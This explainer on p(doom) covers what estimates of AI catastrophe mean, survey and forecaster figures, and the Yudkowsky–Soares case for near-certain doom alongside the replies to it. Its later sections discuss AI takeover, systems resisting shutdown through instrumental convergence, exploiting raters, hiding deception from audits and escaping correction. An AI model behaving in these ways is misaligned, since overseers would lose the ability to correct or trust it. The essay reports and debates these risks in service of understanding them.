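# Are the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI close to zero, and what follows for the choice between courses of action?

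## What does a probability of a good outcome from advanced AI mean?

"Advanced AI" covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Companies train AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour by hand, so a system can end up pursuing aims that its developers did not intend and would not endorse. Researchers call this misalignment. It is the usual explanation of how an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, could happen.

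People who study these risks often estimate their probability, which they call p(doom). The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI. Tyler, a sceptic, asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), meaning the probability that the world would end from any cause, not just AI. The term circulated mostly among AI researchers and LessWrong's readers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public.

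Today p(doom) means a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses control over its future whether or not people survive, usually counts as such a loss. A good outcome means that people build advanced AI, or deliberately decline to, and that humanity survives and keeps control over its future.

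### Degrees of belief

A probability of human extinction expresses how strongly a person believes, given what they know, that it will happen. A casino can find the probability of a roulette number by spinning the wheel many times. But humanity has never gone extinct, as the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, so we can't calculate the probability of extinction from past frequency.

We can measure how strongly someone believes something by the bets they should accept. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance should be willing to buy the ticket for up to 30 cents and sell it for anything more. Bets also show why probabilities should be consistent. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain would pay $1.20 for two tickets, one on each outcome. Only one would pay out, so they would lose 20 cents whatever the weather.

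Extinction is awkward to bet on because nobody would be left to collect. The usual solution is for the optimist to pay first, say $100 today, and for the pessimist to repay a larger sum in ten years if both are still alive. Leaving ordinary interest aside, a pessimist who gives extinction within the decade a 90% chance should agree to repay up to $1,000, or about 26% interest a year. For someone who gives it a 10% chance, the break-even repayment is only $111, or about 1% a year, which makes the bet hard to distinguish from a low-interest loan. Such bets can reveal extreme pessimism, but they are little help in telling whether someone believes 1% or 10%.

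A probability can guide a choice even if no one ever learns whether it was right. A homeowner with a 1-in-500 chance of losing a $300,000 house to fire has reason to pay $600 for insurance, and more if the loss would be ruinous. Whether or not the house burns, the homeowner won't learn if 1 in 500 was the right probability. Decisions about AI have the same structure, but the stakes are larger and the information about the probability is much worse.

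In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The figure reached a wide public through reports such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that journalists and other non-technical people mistake such figures for expert estimates, though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, as saying that people who give these numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers, there is no standard way to calculate the probability, and each estimate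 reflects one person's judgement about timing, technical difficulty and government.

A stranger probably should not defer to Hubinger's 10% as they would to a weather forecast. But Hubinger still had reason to give a number, since a scientist who calls the risk "high" might mean 5% or 80%. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball debated AI, Tegmark gave a p(doom) above 90% and Ball one below 0.1%, a gap that plausibly explains much of their disagreement about policy. Numbers this rough can distinguish views that are far apart, but they can't do much more. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, wrote in 2023 that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% another, and asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure.

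### What a single number leaves out

Even a carefully considered probability is hard to use if the listener does not know exactly what it refers to. People often leave out the outcome, the time span, the condition or the cause.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separately defines three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, in which no humans remain; irreversible collapse of civilisation; and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence and any means of restoring it. Mass death doesn't fit neatly into any of these. If doom means only extinction, someone who expects AI to kill nearly everyone but spare a few thousand could honestly report a p(doom) near zero.

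Two people can give very different values of p(doom), and so seem to disagree about what will happen, when they actually disagree about which outcomes are bad. A commenter on King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) illustrated this with an invented conversation. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, while Bob says his is 5% and that building AI is worth the risk. Both think disempowerment very likely, and neither is much worried that AI will kill everyone. Alice included disempowerment in her number. Bob gives it a 95% probability but left it out, because he considers it an acceptable consequence of building AI.

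Christiano's 2023 estimates show how much one person's figure can vary with the outcome being estimated. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. Someone quoting "Christiano's p(doom)" could therefore justify either 20% or 46%. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* splits the takeover figure into 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for even smarter systems that those systems go on to build. Takeover accounts for 11 of the 20 percentage points for mass death.

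The time span can matter as much. King lists readings ranging from AI killing us within five to ten years to AI killing us within 80 to 200 years, and notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any time. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, over ten years, and to about 52% over the 74 years to 2100. Two people who both hold that belief could seem to disagree sharply because they report the risk over different periods. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is constant, though. Most expect it to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, so someone who expects that arrival in 2045 can give a probability near zero for the next decade and a high one for the century.

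Then there is the condition. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another happens, and the two kinds of number are connected by a simple sum:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if superintelligence) × P(superintelligence) + P(catastrophe if none) × P(none)

Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build superintelligence this century, and an 80% chance of catastrophe if they do. Another is certain that someone will build it, but puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%. If both ignore the risk from less capable AI, both report a 40% chance of catastrophe. For the first person, the obvious remedy is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The second thinks that is impossible, so will work on making superintelligence safer.

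An estimate of p(doom) can also depend on how people respond to the danger. Christiano's 15% for takeover by systems that humans build assumed that people would try to prevent it. He put the probability nearer 50% with no such effort, though he admitted that "no effort" is hard to define. So a low p(doom) may assume that other people will be frightened enough to act, and citing it as a reason to relax would weaken that assumption.

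Fourth, estimates differ in which causes they count. Scribner describes two broad paths to catastrophe: humans turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they lose control of it. Some people use p(doom) for the second alone. The blog post *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to the 2025 book by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a 2.6% probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about 8% that AI is the means of extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way. Its author's p(doom) is therefore 2.6% or roughly 10%, depending on whether misuse counts. Some estimates cover every cause of extinction, not only AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a mean probability of 5% as of March 2026, with about 3 of the 5 percentage points due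 to AI. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total at one in six, with about 10 percentage points due to AI.

Hubinger's estimate is more specific than most because it gives an outcome (all humans dead) and a period (ten years). It is still unclear whether a plague that terrorists designed with an AI's help would count.

### One set of beliefs, three answers

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that he puts the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would happen afterwards. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would, in expectation, kill about half of the people now living, and that it would have about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction.

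Together, these estimates give three figures, any of which could be reported as Shlegeris's p(doom). The chance of a takeover is 35%. The expected share of living people killed by a takeover is 0.35 × 0.5, or 17.5%, which is also a randomly chosen person's chance of dying from this cause. The chance of a takeover that leads to extinction is 0.35 × 0.25, or a little under 9%.

The ten-year period applies only to the takeover. Greenblatt counts any extinction that the takeover causes within 300 years, except where humans make an informed choice to die out. He imagines that most of the deaths would come within a few years but that full extinction may take considerably longer. The 9% is therefore not an estimate of extinction by the mid-2030s, and it refers to a different event from Hubinger's "more than 10%".

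Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at only about 25%, even if AI systems hold effectively all power, because keeping humans alive would take very few of their resources. The main threat to survivors would be industrial expansion on a scale that boils the oceans or takes the Earth apart. Sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and forfeit well below one billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. Even a small motive to spare people might therefore be enough, whether the systems cared themselves or other powerful beings compensated them for it. He thinks such a motive is about 85% likely, with a 20% chance that it fails to help (because the systems are impatient or locked in a race with each other, for example). That leaves a chance of about 70% that the motive exists and suffices. After some smaller adjustments, he puts extinction through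 industrial expansion at 15%. The takeover itself and any active wish to kill people add about 5 and 4 points, which brings the total to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

The weak point is the 85% chance that the systems care about us at least a little. One commenter on the notes put this chance at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt expects everyone to die if the systems have no motive at all to spare us, so this change alone would raise the chance of extinction given takeover to 85% or more. The overall chance of extinction from takeover would rise from 9% to about 30%, even if the chance of takeover stayed the same.

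Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreement on this point should change what anyone does, because people would lose control of the future in a takeover even if they survived it. By that reasoning, the figure to subtract is Shlegeris's 35% rather than his 9%, which leaves at most a 65% chance of a good outcome.

### Odds, bits and "close to zero"

Percentages become misleading near 0% and 100%. Raising the chance of extinction from 99% to 99.9% cuts the chance of survival to a tenth of what it was, though the two percentages look similar. Odds show this difference more clearly. They are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p / (1 − p). Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2 they are measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds.

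| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −4.2 bits |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 bits |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | +10.0 bits |

Evidence multiplies the odds. If a new finding is twice as likely if things go well as if they go badly, it doubles the odds of a good outcome, whatever they were before, which adds one bit to the log odds. Someone who gives catastrophe a 99.9% chance needs about ten such findings, each independent of the rest, to reach an even chance. Lowering the probability of catastrophe from 99% to 90% takes about 3.5 bits of evidence, while lowering it from 50% to 41%, also nine percentage points, takes about half a bit. Some pessimists also treat raising the log odds of a good outcome as the goal.

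A probability of zero has log odds of minus infinity, and no finite amount of evidence could change the mind of someone who really held it. "Close to zero" therefore covers an unlimited range on the log odds scale, and the claim needs a threshold before anyone can act on it.

A hypothetical safety programme shows how much the threshold for "close to zero" matters. The programme costs $100 billion and raises the chance of a good outcome by a tenth of its current value, and without a good outcome all eight billion people die. If the chance is now 5%, the programme raises it to 5.5% and saves 40 million lives in expectation, at $2,500 each. If the chance is now 0.1%, it saves 800,000, at $125,000 each. A donor who can save a life elsewhere for $5,000 should fund the programme only in the first case, while a government that spends millions of dollars per life saved on road safety should fund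 it in both. If the chance is zero, the programme saves nobody, and the money would do more good almost anywhere else.

A person's overall probability of a good outcome also depends on how likely they think it is that superintelligence will be built. Someone may think a good outcome is impossible if anyone builds superintelligence, but also think there is a 30% chance that governments permanently prevent this with a ban. If nothing else destroys humanity's prospects, that person's overall probability of a good outcome is 30%, and it depends on the ban.

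## What estimates do experts, forecasters and AI developers give?

The main surveys put the median chance of an AI catastrophe this century between 2% and 25%. Estimates from named individuals range from below 0.01% to 99.99%. Some of this spread is real disagreement about AI, but a lot of it comes from who answered and which outcome they had in mind.

The most detailed current figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel's ninth round, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes, and the results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models make the forecasts (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

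The best source of AI researchers' probability estimates is still a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI safety leaders answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about particular kinds of harm, and Scribner charts some of their answers.

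| Who answered | When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (panel of 339) | May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 5%; 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Four AI models (AIRO) | September 2026 | Nearly the same | Median 12.3% |
| AI safety leaders (59) | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34%, range 5–95% |
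| AI researchers (1,321) | Autumn 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers (655) | Autumn 2023 | The same, within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI researchers (661) | Autumn 2023 | The same at any time, through human inability to control AI | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| MIT and Queensland experts (272) | Published 2026 | Catastrophic harm from each of several AI risks, 2025–2030 | 12.8% to 21.5%, depending on the risk |

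### Which figures can be compared

The LEAP and AIRO figures count deaths, so they can be compared with each other but not directly with the rest. Suppose terrorists used AI to design a plague that killed a billion people, and humanity then recovered. This would count under LEAP's question but not under the questions for safety leaders and AI researchers. The reverse is true of a takeover that killed nobody but left AI systems permanently in charge. LEAP's numbers are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for p(doom).

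The safety leaders and the AI researchers answered more similar questions, but the safety leaders' question did not name AI as the cause, so strictly it covered nuclear war and natural pandemics too. It also covered only the period to 2100, about 74 years, rather than the next 100 years or all time.

The MIT and Queensland figures differ from all the others in that they assume companies carry on as they do now and cover only 2025 to 2030. Experts gave the highest figure, 21.5%, to dangerous AI capabilities and the lowest, 12.8%, to false information. "Catastrophic harm" must include many harms far short of mass death, since LEAP's experts gave only a 0.3% chance to an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030. The figures should not be added together, because a single disaster could involve several of the risks.

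### Slow and rapid progress

LEAP's experts gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. The figures rose to 1% and 5% for a catastrophe by 2050, and to 2% and 10% for one by 2100.

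The overall median of 5% falls between the two figures for 2100. If one person held all three beliefs, and considered only these two scenarios, we could work out how likely they thought rapid progress was:

2% × (1 − q) + 10% × q = 5%, so q = 3/8, or about 38%

A group's medians don't have to combine this way, and progress could fall between the two scenarios. But the calculation shows how to use the results. A reader who thinks rapid progress is nearly certain, and otherwise trusts the panel, should use a figure close to 10%.

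The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median was 15% with rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each expert's figure for AI by that expert's figure for all causes. The median share was about 67% with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it would play some part in almost any future catastrophe, so their figures partly reflect a broad view of what counts as caused by AI.

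Although the panel gave low odds of mass death, its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, who have made accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments, gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

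LEAP's figures are also not unusually low for forecasters. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and experts put it at 12%.

### Forecasts made by AI models

AIRO takes the median of weekly forecasts from four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, chooses what to read and submits its probabilities with a short rationale.

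On 10 September 2026 the AI models' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47%, close to the experts' 0.3%. The gap was wider for later dates, with the models at 6% and the experts at 2% by 2050, and 12.3% and 5% by 2100. Individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The models' estimates for 2030 were 1.42 times as high under the assumption that progress over the following six months would be faster than they had forecast.

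The reason to take these forecasts seriously is that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But skill on questions that resolve soon may not carry over to forecasts for 2100, which nobody can check yet. The models also probably find human estimates of p(doom) when they search the web, so their forecasts should not count as independent. The forecasts also change over time. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5%, compared with 6% at launch.

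### AI researchers

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. On the question with no time limit, half the researchers gave 5% or less, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which pulled the mean up to 16.2%. But 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task were more likely than bad ones.

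The wording of the question affected researchers' estimates. AI Impacts assigned its three extinction questions at random, and researchers gave a higher probability to catastrophe through human inability to control AI (mean 19.4%) than to catastrophe from AI advances in general (mean 16.2%). Loss of control is only one way that AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be the more probable of the two. The difference of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Mentioning loss of control plausibly made a particular disaster easier to imagine. Differences of a few points between surveys therefore mean very little.

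Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to how AI Impacts framed these questions and to its links with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. Another worry is that people who fear AI are more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The best evidence against this worry is that researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, a result I find hard to attribute to campaigners.

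AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and it does not appear to have published them since. The 2023 figures are therefore the latest available, and they predate most of the progress that worries people now. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of researchers had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38% had said faster. The questions differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

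A University College London team asked researchers an open question about what worries them most about AI, and more than 4,000 answered (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the existential threat was not their main concern. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks and 9% saw more risks than benefits. The team collected the answers in summer 2024, and AI Impacts puts the response rate at only 4%.

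These results are compatible with a median p(doom) of 5%. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about false information, which is already spreading. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

### AI safety leaders

The 59 safety leaders gave a median of 25%, compared with the AI researchers' 5%. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%. Their median date for AGI was 2033. LEAP's experts gave 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, although the two surveys defined AGI differently.

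The obvious objection, which the organisers acknowledged, is that people rarely make a career of preventing a catastrophe they think very unlikely. Critics also argued that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, given them essays by central figures in that cluster, and then presented their answers as the view of the field. One critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk. The organisers replied that many guests probably answered before reading the essays, and that guests' own votes had decided which essays became prominent.

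The choice of invitees may have biased the average estimate in both directions. Inviting only people who work on existential risk raises it compared with surveying AI researchers in general. But critics also doubted that enough invitees came from groups that want to halt AI development, and including more of them would probably have raised it further. The survey is decent evidence of what one influential part of the AI safety community believes, but weak evidence of what a neutral expert would conclude from the same information.

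Survey estimates may depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. These people had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, which may explain part of the difference, but small changes to the question and two years of AI progress may also have contributed.

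The safety leaders also differed in what they meant by disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

### What named individuals have said

Hubinger posted the estimate of more than 10% on X on 8 September 2026 and wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. But Hubinger called the risk from existing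 models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*.

Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, gave no new number but wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as also seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

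In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026), like Gold, objected that no data supported the number. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) took a middle position in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He admitted he did not know how worried to be, but argued that cutting the risk by even 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation.

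Other well-known figures had given estimates before this debate:

- Geoffrey Hinton gave the 10–20% figure on CNN in August 2026, and said in a BBC interview that 10% was "not unreasonable".
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".
- Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%.
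- Eliezer Yudkowsky appears in the same 2025 list at above 95%, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, at above 80%.
- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, appears there at 99.9%, while Scribner gives 99.99%, which leaves a tenth of the chance of survival.

Estimates can change when other people repeat them. Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going very badly, but the Forecasting Research Institute restated this as a 25% chance of human extinction. Shendruk gave 2030 as the deadline for Hubinger's 10% estimate, but a decade from the post would end in 2036. It helps to check the original wording before comparing estimates on a list.

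### How many people put a good outcome near zero

Very high risk estimates are uncommon even among people who work on AI safety. Nine of the 59 safety leaders (15%) put extinction or disempowerment at 70% or more. The highest answer was 95%, which leaves a 5% chance of a good outcome. The published summary does not include their names or the number who answered above 90%.

Grace and colleagues do not report how many AI researchers gave such high answers, but their other figures set a limit. They asked all respondents how likely AI that outperforms people at every task was to have "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction. About 10% of respondents answered 25% or more, another 28% answered between 10% and 25%, and another 20% answered between 5% and 10%. Even if everyone gave the lowest answer in their band, and the rest gave zero, the mean would be:

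0.10 × 25% + 0.28 × 10% + 0.20 × 5% = 6.3%

The actual mean was 9%, which is 2.7 points higher than if everyone had given the lowest answer in their band. Raising one answer from 25% to 90% adds 65 points to it, so at most 2.7 / 65, or about 4%, of respondents can have answered 90% or more. The same calculation gives a limit of 6% for answers of 70% or more. The true shares are probably well below these limits, since few people will have given the lowest answer in their band. Answers to the direct extinction questions were higher and more spread out, so the limits there are looser. On the question with no time limit, at most about 9% of researchers can have answered 90% or more, given the mean and standard deviation.

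The best-known people who give estimates above 90% are Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and Tegmark, all of whom have spent years warning about AI. The heads of AI companies on the 2025 list give much lower estimates, with Amodei at 10–25% and Elon Musk at 10–30%. Both groups have reasons to lean the way they do. A campaigner's work matters more if the danger is great, and a chief executive who gave 95% would struggle to justify building the technology. Counting opinions can't settle whether the small group near 100% is right, because its members rely on specific arguments about why control would fail, and most survey respondents may never have examined those arguments.

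## Why do some people put the odds of a good outcome near zero?

The best-known case for near-certain catastrophe comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) made 43 numbered points about why AGI would kill everyone and why nobody was on course to prevent it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) presented the case to the general public and became a New York Times bestseller. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the two had "reached new heights of unambivalence" in the book.

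The book's title is a conditional claim about what happens if someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. As a blogger's *Book review* points out, the authors don't claim to know when that will happen. They hope it never does, and their website includes a draft treaty.

Yudkowsky is pessimistic even though his standard for success is far below perfect safety. He would accept an AGI that could carry out one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks a team that got that far could probably cut the risk below 5% with slightly more effort, because nearly all the difficulty is in making death less than certain.

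The argument has six steps:

1. Training shapes what an AI system does without fixing what it aims at.
2. Aims that fitted the training diverge from what the developers wanted once the system is far more capable.
3. Most possible aims leave no room for humans.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Nobody gets to try again after the first serious failure.
6. Competition leaves developers no time to be careful.

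Many researchers accept a modest form of each step, but few accept the strong form, which most of the dispute is about.

### Training and aims

To train an AI system, developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and score its output. An algorithm called gradient descent then nudges each number in the direction that would have improved the score. The score depends only on what the system does. A system whose goal is to help people will behave identically to one whose goal is to get high ratings, for as long as helping is the best way to get them.

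Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for how many copies of their genes they passed on (including through relatives), but it produced people who enjoy sex and sugar, and who invented contraception and ice cream once they were clever enough. He adds that the reward used to train an AI is itself unreliable. Human raters make systematic mistakes, so a system that learns perfectly what they reward will also learn to exploit those mistakes. Paul Christiano, who thinks a bad outcome is much less likely, accepts a good deal of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says there is probably no reward signal that we would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as possible.

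Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave the most direct reply in their essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Byrnes (2023) in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Belrose and Pope argue that developers have far more control over a network than anyone has over an animal or a person, because gradient descent acts on every connection, even if nobody understands what the connections do. They also argue that human values are easy for a network to learn and use in making decisions, so an AI would become aligned before it became capable of destroying civilisation.

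Soares, in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, answered that the essay confused knowing with caring. A superintelligence will obviously be able to work out what humans want, he argued, but that gives it no reason to want the same things. Pope replied in the comments that Soares, who admitted he had only skimmed the essay, had missed its claim, which was about which ideas come to drive a network's decisions and not just which ideas it contains.

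Pope's version is stronger and exposes a weakness in the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could hardly have given early humans a desire to spread their genes, since they had no idea what genes were. A language model already has a rich concept of human values before its developers begin to shape its aims. But it also has a concept of what a rater would approve of, and a model that aims for approval scores higher wherever raters make mistakes. The essay gives good reason to expect roughly the right aims, but it is hard to infer a 99% chance of safety from that.

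This first step would be false if developers could read a system's aims directly from the network, or could show that training reliably produces the intended ones. *AGI Ruin* is pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. It argues that learning that a moderately capable system is plotting against us would not tell us how to build a powerful one that isn't, and that training a system until the warning signs disappear would partly teach it to hide them.

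Christiano called this pessimism unreasonable and said Yudkowsky was mostly ignorant of the field. The field has advanced since. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei reports that Anthropic can identify tens of millions of "features" in its model Claude that correspond to human ideas. Anthropic has begun to use such methods to audit new models for deception before release. But an audit can miss deception, so finding none is much weaker evidence than a result from a method that could show there was none.

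### From weak systems to strong ones

Even if today's methods produce decent aims, the pessimists expect those aims to fail in a much more capable system. Their argument probably depends more on this step than on any other.

Some people put the odds near zero partly because they think more training improves a system's understanding of the world without necessarily improving its aims. If a system has false beliefs about bridges, it will make bad predictions about them, and training will fix those beliefs. But a system may do well on every test despite having slightly wrong aims, which leaves training with no errors to correct. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment.

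The same aim can also lead to different behaviour when new options appear. A weak system that aims for high ratings has to please its raters, but a strong one could take over the rating process and stop anyone from ever taking it back.

Developers might try to guard against wrong aims by building in corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction and shutdown. But almost any aim gives a system a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't achieve much while switched off. MIRI tried and failed to describe mathematically an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. Yudkowsky compares training for corrigibility to teaching a system arithmetic with one exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn the exception for the sums in its training, but he expects the exception to break down on new sums.

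Christiano thinks developers can avoid the sudden leap in capability that this argument relies on. They will keep training their systems as the systems gradually become more intelligent, so each version will be only somewhat more capable than the last one tested. He prefers a comparison with animal breeding, because breeders choose what they select for. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility would quite likely keep those traits across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond that range. He considers MIRI's failure weak evidence, because such a small group would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

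Soares argues that AI's good behaviour so far shouldn't reassure us about much smarter AI. Suppose we trained squirrels to reproduce, and they did it very well. Nobody would expect them to invent birth control, so the fact that they hadn't would tell us nothing about what much smarter squirrels would do.

He is right that if a theory predicts trouble only above some threshold, the absence of trouble below it is little evidence against the theory. But it is no evidence for the theory either, so the theory needs other support. Human evolution is a single case, and Christiano and Pope both give reasons to doubt that it resembles machine learning.

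The step would be false if a system's aims drifted slowly enough for developers to notice and correct them in each new version. But if its best strategy changed suddenly at some threshold, most obviously when it became able to escape correction, the step would be true. Amodei rejects the pessimists' conclusion but shares this worry. He thinks hidden flaws are particularly likely to show up when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they could then do many more things, including deceiving people.

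### Room for humans

Two older ideas support the claim that most aims are dangerous. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system with any level of intelligence can have almost any aim. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some things, such as money, computers and not being switched off, are useful for nearly every aim. A superintelligence whose only aim was to prove theorems could use more computers, and people would be using land and energy that could run them. People might also switch it off or build a rival. It could therefore have good reason to get rid of them, even if it bore them no ill will.

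Amodei criticizes a version of this argument in which training on many tasks inevitably teaches an AI to seek power, because power helps with all of them. He thinks its proponents mistake a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often such tidy arguments turn out wrong. He says one of its hidden assumptions is that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up many humanlike personas from the text they first learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to go about its work, so the model need not derive its methods from its goals.

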